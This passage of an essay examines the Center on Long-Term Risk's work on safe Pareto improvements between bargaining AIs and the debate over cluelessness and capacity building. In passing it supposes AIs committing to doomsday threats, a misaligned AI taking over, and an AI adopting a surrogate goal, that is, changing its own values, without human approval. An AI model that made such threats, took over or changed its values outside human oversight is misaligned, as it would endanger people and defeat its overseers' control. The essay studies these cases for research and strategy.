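Such a condition might not have prevented anything, however. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training. Anthropic had worked on the technique at the same time as CLR, so it might have adopted inoculation prompting anyway. A condition binds only the people who agree to it. CLR can decide when to lobby for a technique, but once it publishes a paper, others can use the technique whenever they choose.

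### Safe Pareto improvements

CLR's other agenda deals with conflict between powerful AI systems. CLR has much more control over timing here because few other people work on the subject. Such systems might be able to make commitments that others can verify, for instance by handing a negotiation to a program with fixed instructions. This could help them cooperate, but it could also commit them to incompatible demands. For example, two AIs might each commit to demanding 60% of the same resource before either could check what the other had done.

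A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave the first formal account in 2022. Let *p* be the list of strategies that the parties would otherwise have followed, and let *uᵢ(p)* be what party *i* gets as a result. A change *f* is an SPI for a set of strategies *P* if

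*uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)* for every party *i* and every *p* in *P*.

"Safe" means that this holds for every *p* in the set, so nobody has to know in advance which strategies the parties will choose.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda on SPIs, by DiGiovanni, describes two parties negotiating over the values of a future superintelligent AI. A demands 50% of the influence. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to more than 100%, so the device goes off. Now suppose both parties keep their demands but add a clause: if the other side has a similar clause and the demands clash, each will try to take control without using doomsday devices. They still fight, but the result is better for both. In a gentler version, they simulate a war and accept its outcome.

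Another kind of SPI is a surrogate goal. An agent makes its successor care slightly more about some new thing than about what the agent originally valued, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the new thing instead. If the new thing is harmless to lose, carrying out the threat does much less damage. This matters for s-risks because a powerful agent might cause enormous suffering to carry out a threat.

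DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually robust because the parties don't have to agree on a fair division, which even advanced AIs might fail to do. The parties also keep the same demands, since raising them would make conflict more likely and lowering them would make a party easier to exploit.

### Why SPIs might fail, and how promoting them could do harm

If SPIs benefit everyone, sufficiently advanced AIs might adopt them without CLR's help. DiGiovanni thinks this is likely, but not overwhelmingly so. One party may fear that others will bargain harder once they know it will accept a less destructive form of conflict. The parties may also insist on different SPIs, which would leave them with a new version of their original dispute. In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé proved that each party would prefer to take part under certain demanding assumptions. For instance, the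 parties commit independently of each other, and each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments.

People could also rule out SPIs by accident. AI developers might sensibly forbid a system from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed all humans, the surviving system could not get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available to consult, though a developer might understandably hesitate to add one.

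Promoting SPIs could backfire, because parties who expect conflict to do little damage may take more risks. In an invented example, an AI can demand 50 units of a resource, which the other side will certainly accept, or 80 units, which it will accept 70% of the time. If a refusal leads to a war in which the AI would lose 100 units, the larger demand is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 100 = 26 on average, so the AI asks for 50. If the AI instead expects a simulated war in which it would lose only 10, the larger demand is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 10 = 53, so it asks for 80. If the other side then turns out not to accept simulated wars, there is a 30% chance of a real one, where previously there was none.

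SPI researchers have proposed conditions to exclude this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. This may be too weak. An AI might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expected an SPI when it set its demand. If it had known beforehand that there would be no SPI, it would have demanded 50%. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the AI to make the demand it would have made with that knowledge. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

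Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so teaching AIs to avoid hasty commitments might delay the ones that an SPI needs. Waiting is also risky for CLR. If it held back its advice until the conditions for giving it were excellent, earlier commitments could already have made the advice useless.

DiGiovanni responds by starting with requests that seem unlikely to do harm. CLR tests current models for clear mistakes, such as misunderstanding what an SPI is or endorsing an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) gives his rough sense of which mistakes are unambiguous. CLR also plans to ask AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this is easy, without asking for far-reaching changes to training. It is developing a benchmark of how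 well AIs can do SPI research. By default it will keep the benchmark private, since companies could use it to improve their models' general reasoning. The middle position is most convincing here, because CLR acts on the parts that look safe and leaves the rest for later.

### Judging when the conditions hold

The best argument for setting conditions on when to use capacity is that they can prevent premature action without sacrificing preparation. Suppose an intervention is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting now has an expected value of zero, and so does never acting. If CLR instead waits and acts only if the intervention passes a test, which it would pass 60% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it is bad, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5. Even a mediocre test is therefore an improvement. If the intervention passes, people already know how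 to carry it out, whereas a group that began training only then might be years late.

All of that gain comes from the difference between 60% and 30%. If the test approves good and bad interventions equally often, the expected value returns to zero, and if it approves bad ones more often, waiting and then acting does harm. CLR has to design the test with much the same knowledge that left it unsure about the intervention. DiGiovanni writes in the memo on robustness that the most notable of the hard-to-estimate factors are undiscovered crucial considerations about how an intervention could backfire. A list of conditions can't cover these because nobody has thought of them yet.

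The objection is weaker for some questions than for others. Researchers found out by experiment, within months, whether inoculation prompting leaves triggers behind. By studying newer models, they may also learn whether AIs tend to lock in reckless commitments. But they cannot find out by experiment whether preventing a war between AIs leads to less suffering over millions of years. A gate is therefore most useful when the goal is clearly good and the doubt is about the method. Preventing sadism in AI comes close to meeting both conditions, which supports CLR's choice of topic.

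CLR keeps much of its readiness research private, so outsiders cannot tell how it handles the harder questions. For 2026, CLR planned to identify conditions for using its persona and SPI work safely, analyse how that work might backfire, and watch for developments that would signal readiness.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has published very little about the results of its work on readiness conditions. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports progress on personas and SPIs but none on readiness conditions, though it mentions one summer fellow working on broader s-risk strategy. As of December 2026, CLR's public list of research has no entry from that year setting out such conditions. The SPI agenda comes closest, since it discusses demands, timing and backfire risks, but it does not specify what would have to happen before CLR asked companies for more.

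Some secrecy may be reasonable, since a detailed account of how to cause conflict between AIs could help the wrong people. But it also prevents donors from checking whether the conditions are strict, or whether CLR would follow them when a promising opportunity came up. Donors would learn a lot from even one published case in which CLR had an intervention ready but held it back because its conditions weren't met.

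## The case that capacity building is as uncertain as direct intervention

DiGiovanni wrote CLR's agenda on SPIs, but in essays published under his own name he raises a problem that no set of conditions would solve. He argues that unawareness leaves nobody with impartial grounds for preferring any action to any other, so people who can't tell whether direct interventions do good or harm can't tell for capacity building either. He made this argument in a four-essay series in 2025 and restated it more briefly in June 2026.

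### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni's argument is about impartial preferences. An impartial preference favors one action over another because of an impartial comparison of all their possible consequences for every sentient being, however distant. The argument has three premises.

- The normative premise is about what justifies an impartial preference for A. One has to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in A's favour is not enough by itself.
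- The conceptual premise is that someone whose understanding of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds for expecting this idealised self to rank A above B, below B or level with it. She shouldn't assign precise expected values, and she shouldn't force herself to make a best guess either.
- The empirical premise is that, because of unawareness, everybody's understanding really is that coarse for any two actions.

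It follows that nobody is justified in having an impartial preference for any action over any other.

DiGiovanni's normative premise requires people only to form an expectation about what their idealised selves would conclude. An idealised self with a perfect grasp of physics might know how a tossed coin will land, but ordinary people can still sensibly give heads a 50% chance, because heads and tails are equally plausible conclusions. The difficulty arises when the possibilities are not equally plausible and nobody can tell which is more likely.

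DiGiovanni (2025) models this problem in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. For example, a misaligned AI that takes over the world might fill the reachable universe with paperclips, or it might leave 1% of that universe to humans. One reasonable weighing gives these outcomes probabilities of 80% and 20%, and another reverses them. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth 10 (invented figures), the takeover has an expected value of 2 on the first weighing and 8 on the second, so it is neither better nor worse than a future worth exactly 5.

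DiGiovanni compares strategies using the liberal rule from Greaves's discussion, by which one strategy is better than another only if it does better on every weighing. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen had already used this rule, known as the maximality rule, in *Maximal Cluelessness* to question many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed. DiGiovanni won't average the weighings into a single number, because he thinks any way of averaging them would be arbitrary.

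DiGiovanni gives two reasons for the empirical premise. The first concerns possibilities nobody has thought of. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds (AI systems that may be able to suffer) learns that her campaign could help misaligned AIs win people's sympathy and take over. Whether she should expect the considerations she is still missing to make the campaign look worse too, and by how much, depends on how people come up with ideas. Enthusiasts for action may mostly think of arguments in its favor, and timid people may mostly think of ways it could go wrong. Friends, reading and chance also affect which ideas occur to people. She doesn't know which way these influences bias the set of considerations she has thought of, and DiGiovanni argues that her ignorance doesn't justify assuming there is no bias.

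The other reason is that sorting the future into categories doesn't help enough. An analyst can make the categories cover every possibility, but each category still contains futures of very different value, so she has the same difficulty within each one.

DiGiovanni works through an example with numbers. Someone does research on AI control, which means ways to keep an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Suppose this lowers the chance that a rogue AI colonises space by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance that benevolent humans do so by 1 point, that malevolent humans do so by 0.1, and that something else happens by 0.9. Suppose the four futures are worth 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0. The research is then worth

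−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058.

If the benevolent human future is worth 0.2 instead of 2.0, the total becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni says that he made up his ranges, and that this is the point, since nobody has grounds for narrower ones. That's fair, but ranges this wide almost guarantee an unclear sign, so the example illustrates the empirical premise without giving it much independent support.

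Better support would come from a record of people misjudging whether an action helps or harms. Many people who care about animals, for example, thought it clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef. Then they noticed that those people might eat small animals instead, which means many more animals for the same amount of meat. In *AMA*, DiGiovanni's July 2026 question session on the EA Forum, one participant objected that people had often known about such risks early on and had merely misjudged how serious they were. The participant added that effective altruists now mostly refine ideas they already had in 2016. DiGiovanni answered that they had arguably known the risks only in coarse outline, which he also counts as unawareness. This adds cases to his record but makes it less striking, because most misjudgments involve some detail that nobody had pictured clearly.

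DiGiovanni's argument doesn't remove other reasons for acting. A person can still keep her promises, be compassionate and look after the people she loves, none of which requires adding up consequences across the whole cosmos. Some philosophers would also let her set aside the effects she is clueless about and decide based on the rest. But relying on ordinary morality may not avoid the problem entirely. In a discussion of *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the notice for a 2026 essay contest about the argument, someone relayed a judge's remark that any plausible morality has to count consequences somewhere, since saving two drowning children is better than saving one, and that somebody should explain how to do this without cluelessness becoming a problem again.

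### Deferring to successors

A capacity builder could accept all of this about direct interventions and still think her own strategy is different, because her successors will have thought of more possibilities and she can leave the choice to them. DiGiovanni reconstructs this reasoning as a principle of deference, on which what we do now is as good as the choices we should expect it to lead our successors to make, judged by our values and their beliefs.

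Let *s* be what we do now and *s′* what a successor does as a result. Let *p* be any reasonable set of probabilities for us to hold, and *q* the successor's own probabilities. The principle is then roughly

value of *s* under *p* = average, under *p*, of the value of *s′* under *q*, for every *p*.

We have to average because we don't know which *s′* the successor will choose. Both sides of the equation use our ethical standard, so we don't defer to successors with other values. Defenders add that we can estimate the right-hand side reasonably well, and that it is large and positive for capacity building because people with more money and knowledge will probably find a good use for them. The principle is most plausible when our action affects the world mainly through the successor's later decisions.

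DiGiovanni relies on deference too, since he asks what an idealised self would conclude. He thinks this differs from deferring to a successor, who has new evidence and therefore different reasons. The idealised self considers the evidence a person has today, but without her limits of time and brainpower. He isn't confident about this distinction and says his argument would work without the idealised self.

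His objections to capacity building itself depend on how much it changes the world along the way.

### High-footprint capacity and the power of "our values"

High-footprint forms of capacity building, which visibly change the world, include growing a movement, promoting values widely, gaining influence over how companies and governments develop AI, and trying to make civilisation wiser. The usual argument for them is that the more power people with our values hold in future, the better the future will be by our standards. History seems to support this argument, which doesn't seem to depend on the details of how the future unfolds.

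DiGiovanni thinks the power of "our values" is too coarse a variable to steer, because it combines many things, including access to advanced AI, influence over governments and armies, ideas that spread easily, bargaining strength, the ability to lock in values, and protection from extinction. Increasing one of these may reduce another by more. For instance, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might strengthen liberal democratic values, but the hurry might also make a misaligned AI more likely. Movements also draw attention to whatever they warn about, with effects their founders may not want.

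A movement against s-risks can measure some of its influence by counting its members and money and by seeing whether AI companies respond when it contacts them. These are signs of its power over the next few years. How much influence its values will have after machines far more capable than people have settled other star systems is a separate question, and the argument for high-footprint capacity depends on a connection between the two.

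Even an action that mostly works as intended can have an unclear sign. DiGiovanni has a toy case in which an action moves 10% of probability from a middling future to a good one, and 1% from the middling future to a terrible one. Let *G* be how much better the good future is than the middling one, and *T* how much worse the terrible one is. Then

change in expected value = 0.10 × *G* − 0.01 × *T*.

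If *G* is 1 and *T* is 20, the change is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. If *G* is 5 and *T* is 1, it is 0.5 − 0.01 = +0.49. The action does harm whenever *T* is more than ten times *G*. Everybody agrees on which future is best and which is worst, and the person knows exactly how far her action shifts the probabilities, but she still can't tell whether to take it because she can't say how the two gaps, *G* and *T*, compare.

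Unlike DiGiovanni's altruist, people who work on s-risks think the worst futures are enormously worse than the middling ones, so they can usually rule out the figures that make the action look good. For them, the action's value depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers the chance of the terrible future. This question is narrower than the one the altruist faces, which helps if they can answer it. But a 1% shift towards disaster, which somebody with other priorities might accept for the sake of the 10%, would be enough to make them regret the action. Movement growth could easily cause a shift of that size without anyone detecting it.

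### Low-footprint capacity and the view from today

Low-footprint forms of capacity building change little besides the capacity itself. DiGiovanni's examples are saving money, contacting a few influential people with very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively. Much of CLR's private work on readiness fits this description. A person who has more money and information in the future should make better choices than she could now, if everything else stays the same.

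DiGiovanni grants that this kind of capacity could help successors find interventions that are good from their perspective, or carry them out better. But he denies that this settles whether to build it, because the people deciding today have to judge whether capacity building is good on balance from their own perspective.

A case he describes shows the difference, with numbers added here for illustration. Suppose a woman will take a gamble when the decisive moment comes unless she stops to think now. Compared with doing nothing, the gamble is worth +10 on one reasonable weighing and −10 on another. If she stops to think, she will instead take a careful action worth +2 on the first weighing and +1 on the second. The careful action is better than doing nothing on both weighings, but thinking first also means giving up the gamble. Compared with not stopping to think, thinking first is therefore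 8 worse on the first weighing and 11 better on the second. Because it is worse on one weighing and better on the other, she has no impartial reason to think first under the maximality rule. This holds even if her values never change and the thinking itself has no side effects.

Most people will find that hard to accept, and with good reason. A donor chooses capacity building because she doesn't trust gambles of this kind, yet here the gamble still counts fully against her cautious choice. The result follows from the maximality rule, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the rule.

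In practice, saving and research have side effects. DiGiovanni imagines a donor who saves money to donate later instead of spending it on herself. Other people follow her example, and an urgent project that might have done a lot of good goes unfunded. In his other example, someone spends her free evenings thinking about robust interventions instead of virtue ethics. This changes which strategies come to mind later, and she ends up trying something worse than she would have by default. DiGiovanni knows these examples sound like nitpicking. He thinks this is because people give intended consequences a special status and imagine their future selves as perfectly consistent continuations of their present ones.

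The examples are much weaker than the one about the race to build AI. They describe possible effects, but give little reason to think these are as large as the benefits of having money and knowledge when they are needed. But in the discussions around the essay competition, DiGiovanni said that his main objection doesn't depend on these examples. His objection is that we understand the full consequences of any concrete plan to build capacity only very roughly, and that they plausibly include large unintended effects on what gets locked in. He compares such plans to distributing bednets, whose indirect effects seem to outweigh the direct ones.

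One proposal is that capacity building might offset any bad effects it has today by producing people who will later know how to undo them. DiGiovanni answers that some damage will be irreversible by the time anybody knows how to fix it. The attempt to produce successors who share our values might also fail, and then nobody would want to repair the damage.

Relying on successors to fix mistakes works fairly well for ordinary ones. A later director can change a bad funding policy, and donors who saved too much can still spend the money. But it fails for lock-in, which by definition nobody can undo and where a mistake would do the most harm. A capacity builder who relies on later repairs should therefore at least avoid projects that could affect what gets locked in before her successors are ready. Saving money is probably less likely to do that than gaining influence over an AI company.

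### What critics replied in 2026

The EA Forum's competition invited people to attack the argument. PhilEvents' *CFP*, a call for papers addressed to philosophers, advertised a special prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution, on top of smaller prizes. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that people submitted 76 essays.

One reply was that people can compare two actions without adding up all their consequences. A donor who prefers a well-tested malaria charity to an untested one has a specific reason, which is the evidence that the tested charity saves children. She has looked for an equally weighty reason on the other side and hasn't found one. There may be reasons nobody has thought of, but they should only make her less certain. Similarly, people reasonably expect the sun to rise tomorrow even though nobody can list every astronomical accident that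 might stop it.

DiGiovanni accepts that there are reasons in favour of particular actions, but he denies that anybody can tell where the balance lies. He thinks past reversals and the coarseness of our categories are positive evidence that weighty reasons lie on both sides, so he isn't relying on the bare possibility of hidden reasons. The sunrise is also a poor comparison, because physicists understand why it happens and people have watched it every morning of recorded history, whereas nobody has seen how a research institute affects the next million years. Critics have also given specific reasons against capacity building, so a comparison of known reasons might not favour it.

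Another entrant gave a pragmatic defence of simple and robust arguments. Suppose a box holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and a gambler has seen 99 of them, all red. If he began by treating every possible pattern of colours as equally likely, the last ball still has a 50% chance of being blue, because he can learn nothing about it from the others. If he began by expecting simple patterns, it is over 99% likely to be red. He may have no theoretical reason to prefer either starting point, but he can adopt the one that lets him learn. An altruist could likewise assume that simple, well-supported arguments are a better guide than long speculative ones.

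DiGiovanni had already considered a similar idea. He agrees that an argument with few steps is more likely to be right than one with many, but he sees no reason why a great many complicated effects should add up to something small. The entrant responded by assuming from the outset that the difference between two actions is usually no larger than what a single individual might experience. The evidence for bednets is strong enough to outweigh that assumption, while speculation about their effects on the far future barely changes it.

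For anyone worried about s-risks, the entrant's assumption creates a bigger problem than the one it solves. The case for working on s-risks rests on small and uncertain chances of affecting enormous amounts of suffering, and people who adopt the assumption have to disregard such chances. They escape cluelessness, but they also lose most of the reason to build this kind of capacity.

A third group of critics asks how crude a person's models must be before she is clueless. Ordinary decisions also involve crude models and unforeseen events, and nobody thinks people are clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that there is a principled threshold, which a person has passed when her comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

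One shortlisted entry tested this with a series of cases, assuming that human extinction is bad. The first is a button that is certain to kill everyone, and not pressing it is clearly better than pressing it. The second is stopping a malevolent superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone, which is slightly less clear because humanity might survive the attempt and become more careful. The cases become steadily more realistic, moving through nuclear war and lobbying the American government and ending with general community building on nuclear risk and on AI safety. The better choice becomes a little more doubtful at each step, and nobody can say at which step the justification fails.

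The series counts against the most sweeping version of the conclusion, but DiGiovanni doesn't defend that version. He accepts that comparisons can be justified in artificial cases, and that much more knowledge might in principle justify some real ones, though he thinks this would be very hard to achieve. Even if the boundary between justified and unjustified comparisons is unclear, it doesn't follow that any real choice falls on the justified side. The order of the cases also counts against capacity building, since the entry places community building further from the clearly justified cases than asking a government to take nuclear risks seriously.

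### The prize-winning essays

The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. They gave first prize to Elliott Thornley, and Vinding shared second prize with an author writing as "Impartial Partially". Nobody received the $50,000. Aldred and Tremlett report that the winning essays had not significantly changed the judges' minds, and the special prize remains open. The judges know the argument very well but were hardly neutral, since DiGiovanni wrote it and credits Clifton with key points, and Mogensen had defended a forerunner.

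Thornley accepts imprecise expected values but argues that they still rule some actions out. Suppose, with invented figures, that A is worth +10 on one weighing and −10 on another, that B is worth −10 and +10, and that C is worth −1 on both. Neither A nor B is better than C on both weighings. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 on both, so the coin toss is impartially preferable to C.

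If this argument works, it refutes the claim that no such preference is ever justified, but it gives little support to capacity building. A cautious option with middling results on every weighing could be worse than the coin toss, or better if its results were slightly above zero, and people would need to know which. Clifton called the argument really neat, but he doubted that anyone could identify such actions in practice. He also thought that being best on a single weighing was very weak support for an action that might look terrible on others.

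Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, rejects the maximality rule and defends capacity building directly. He considers an action whose expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from a tiny loss to a gain of a million. By the maximality rule there is no verdict. If a scrap of new evidence then lifts the bottom of the range just above zero, the action is suddenly better without qualification. Vinding finds it implausible that the scrap should decide everything while the possible million counts for nothing. He proposes that justification comes in degrees. For a range from *L* to *H* that straddles zero, one simple measure is

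*D* = (*L* + *H*) / (*H* − *L*),

which runs from −1 (fully worse than doing nothing) to +1 (fully better). The bednet donation with a range from −4 to +10 gets 6/14, or about 0.43. A bonus of 1 raises this to 8/14, or about 0.57, although under the maximality rule the same bonus made no difference. Vinding has a similar measure for comparing two actions, which divides the distance between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of half their widths. The woman who could stop to think before her gamble gets 1.5/10.5, or about 0.14, in favour of thinking first. That is a weak preference, but it is the one most people would expect.

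Vinding offers these formulas only as examples. Clifton pointed out that they have a technical flaw, because adding the same background consequences to both actions can reverse which one comes out ahead. Clifton and DiGiovanni raised a more serious worry about where the ranges come from. If a donor can't say whether the bednets' range is −4 to +10 or −10 to +4, then *D* could be 0.43 or −0.43, and the formula doesn't help the donor choose. DiGiovanni says that when he weighs all the considerations about two real actions, he sees no reason to put the top of the range further from zero than the bottom.

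Vinding thinks the arguments for building capacity, at least the low-footprint kind, are stronger than the arguments against it, and that much of its value lies in being able to respond to considerations nobody has thought of yet. He agrees with DiGiovanni that any such plan will plausibly have large side effects that people can estimate only coarsely, but he thinks this weakens the justification without removing it. DiGiovanni replied that if the estimates are coarse enough, the degree of justification becomes so vague that the old problem returns, and he puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a particular plan is better.

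Vinding also suggested comparing the strategy that looks best with the one that looks worst, since a difference should be easiest to see there. Finding one would show that people aren't completely clueless, but a donor choosing between a research fellowship and a promising direct intervention would need a much finer comparison, because each option looks good to some people. Vinding's case also covers only part of capacity building. He is more tentative about high-footprint forms, whose effects seem to him harder to anticipate and control, and these include the movement that CRS wants to build over several generations.

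## The case for direct work now instead of more capacity

Some people would rather act now than keep building capacity, for one of two reasons. Some accept that nobody can assess how an action affects the far future, so they act on the effects people can assess, which mostly means relieving suffering that exists today. Others still want to shape the far future, but capacity achieves nothing until somebody uses it, and they worry that after lock-in it may be too late.

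### Acting on the effects people can assess

Jesse Clifton, who led CLR until January 2025, helped develop a formal version of the near-term view. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who can't tell which of two actions is better overall should set aside, or "bracket", the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. For example, a donor has a reason to buy a bednet for a child who would otherwise catch malaria, even if the donor is clueless about how this would affect everyone else.

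Their example, which comes from Mogensen, is a choice between bednets and a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. Suppose a net is worth 10 to the child it saves and a wish is worth 1 to the child who gets it. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance of running out is 30%. If she pays for nets, more children survive, which could speed up technological progress or damage the environment, so the chance could be anything from 20% to 80%. (Kollin and colleagues start this range at 30%, but then the nets could never be better for future generations, and the donor wouldn't be clueless about them.)

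The wish is worth 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6 in total. The nets are worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 30 at one end of the range and 10 − 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = −60 at the other, so the donor can't say which donation is better overall. She should then look for a group of beneficiaries for whom she can compare the donations, and which she can't enlarge without losing the comparison. The two children form such a group, and for them the nets are better by 9. Adding future generations would make the answer unclear again, so she leaves them out and buys the nets. If she finds several such groups, she should choose the nets only if the wish isn't better for any of them.

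Greaves and MacAskill denied that reasonable uncertainty about the far future goes this deep. They don't think any reasonable weighing of the evidence puts work on AI risk as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. Other longtermists have argued that lock-in makes the distant future easier to predict, since an event like human extinction would determine much of what happens afterward. Kollin and colleagues reply that knowing an outcome's value doesn't help if we can't tell whether our actions make it more likely. Following the philosopher Friederich, they point out that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and that warnings about catastrophic risks could give bad actors ideas.

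Bracketing doesn't justify the younger Tomasik's conclusion about seat belts, though. The chickens and fish that a survivor eats live in the near future, and their suffering is fairly predictable, so the donor can't leave them out just because they complicate the calculation. Someone who came to s-risks out of concern for all sentient beings might therefore prioritize farm animal welfare over bednets.

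### Different ways of grouping the effects

DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier raised an objection to this kind of reasoning. A donor can favor bednets by calling herself confident that they save lives and clueless about their long-term effects. She could equally pick out one possible future with an astronomical number of happy lives, call herself confident that the nets make it less likely by slightly raising the risk of extinction, and call herself clueless about everything else. Grouping the effects this way counts against the nets.

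Clifton gives an example of how such a conflict could arise even among near-term effects. A campaign to reduce meat eating spares farmed animals, but fewer farms may leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. If the donor can't compare these effects, the campaign comes out better for a group built around the farmed animals and worse for one built around the wild animals. Bracketing then gives her no more guidance than ordinary consequentialism does.

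Requiring all the groups to agree stops people from choosing whichever grouping supports what they already wanted to do. But to give an answer often enough, bracketing needs a good way of dividing up the world. Individuals seem the natural units, but almost any action changes the timing of conceptions and so changes who is born. Some happy people will exist only if the donor buys nets, which favors buying them, but others will exist only if she doesn't. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. A region of the far future might contain a happy person whatever she does, so she is clueless about the region and can set it aside. This produces the near-term verdict, but a region doesn't seem to matter morally apart from whoever lives in it.

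*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends using individuals as the units. Here we ask which option is better for each person, leave out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the effects on the rest. Kollin and colleagues had rejected this procedure because of cases like this one. Option A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Bob or Carol, depending on a fact we know nothing about. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Carol would get nothing under A. We can't tell which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so only Ann counts, and the procedure selects A, even though B is certain to produce a total of 20 and A a total of 11.

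Impartial Partially accepts this result because only Ann has a definite ground for complaint. People who want as little suffering as possible will find the result harder to accept, because if the numbers measured suffering prevented, they would be choosing an option that is certain to prevent less.

The method also has trouble with people who don't exist yet. Clifton found the case for it compelling but asked how it treats people who will exist only if we choose one of the options. Impartial Partially answers that someone who would exist only under A, and would then suffer terribly, has a definite objection to A, even if we don't know how likely she is to exist. If A also saves somebody from malaria, the balance may be unclear, and either choice may be permissible. Some possible victims of s-risks would likewise exist only if we act, and others only if we don't, so a donor who can't compare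 the two groups is clueless again.

Even if bracketing overcomes these problems, it doesn't yet settle whether to build capacity. Kollin and colleagues concede that their rule for sequences of choices may fail to recommend gathering information when people clearly should gather it. A researcher may hope to learn something that would let her assess effects she now has to set aside. Until the theory can account for the value of such learning, it is less useful for comparing bednets with research than for comparing them with wishes.

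### A deadline for using capacity

People who keep their long-term aims can start with a simple calculation. Let *k* be the factor by which delay multiplies what a unit of money achieves, and let *p* be the chance of using the money before lock-in. A unit spent now achieves 1 and a unit saved achieves *p* × *k* on average, so waiting pays only if

*p* > 1/*k*.

If delay triples what money achieves, saving it is better than spending it now only if the chance of using it in time exceeds one third. At a 50% chance, saved money achieves 1.5 times as much on average as money spent today, and at 25% it achieves 0.75 times as much.

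The value of *p* depends on both when lock-in happens and whether whoever holds the money decides to spend it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that lock-in comes late enough, and a separate 50% chance that a cautious organisation will be satisfied by then that it is safe to act. The chance of using the money is then 30%, so waiting is worse than spending now even with a threefold gain. Strict conditions of the kind CLR wants to set reduce the risk of doing harm, but they also reduce *p*.

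Tripling resources also takes years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when work to improve the AI transition matters most, puts past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At 25%, resources triple in about five years, and at 10% in between eleven and twelve. One year at 25% multiplies resources by only 1.25, so if growth is the only benefit, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the chance of still being in time is above 80%. The right discovery could increase the value of money faster than that.

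Some resources take longer to put to use than others. Forethought considers a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027. The AI safety community probably couldn't spend most of its money effectively by then, and outreach to students would be worth much less than if automation came in 2035. Forethought concludes that people who can already do useful work probably have the most influence on preventing an AI takeover if automation comes soon, while money has more influence if it comes somewhat later. It also concludes that efforts to improve a future without a takeover have the most influence if automation is more than ten years away. Neither conclusion is specifically about s-risks, which could arise with or without a takeover. But an experienced s-risk researcher can also start useful work immediately, while a donor's savings may take years to spend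 well.

### How much time may be left

The time left depends partly on the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A commenter on Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), an essay about drawing more people into work on AI risk, expected AI that outperforms top human experts around 2028. Forethought also considers full automation of AI research by the end of 2035 or 2045, but doesn't estimate which date is most likely.

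AI has been improving fast. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026) describes a dramatic change, within about ten months, in how much ordinary knowledge work AI can do. Anthropic's Mythos model reached the ceiling of METR's test of how long a task AI can complete, and METR, an independent evaluator, is building a new version. There are also anecdotes of coding agents noticeably speeding up work at the leading AI companies. We would expect this early in a shift to fully automated AI research, but it doesn't show when the shift will be complete.

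Forecasts by people in the field may lean towards early dates. In the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x risk AGI timelines* (2026), a commenter observed that anyone who thinks AGI is very far away is less likely to become an AI safety leader. Another participant agreed that the survey understated the disagreement, and pointed out that AI Futures, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, had very broad forecasts of superintelligence. S-risk researchers might also have months or decades between AGI and lock-in.

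The harshest assumption is that AGI ends all chance of influence. In that case, a donor who sees a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 should wait until then only if waiting more than doubles what her money achieves. Two years of 25% annual growth would multiply her money by only about 1.6. If she sees a 50% chance by the end of 2035 instead, 10% annual growth would be enough, since nine years of it would multiply her money by about 2.4.

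### Trainees and AI assistants

A short deadline weakens the case for training people. Bergal, who helps to fund capacity building at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that getting an equally talented friend to spend a career on important work could almost double your lifetime impact. In her team's 2023 survey of people working, or likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. But her estimate assumes that the friend has a whole career ahead. If the friend needs a year of training, that year hardly matters when lock-in is thirty years away, but it takes up half the remaining time when lock-in is two years away.

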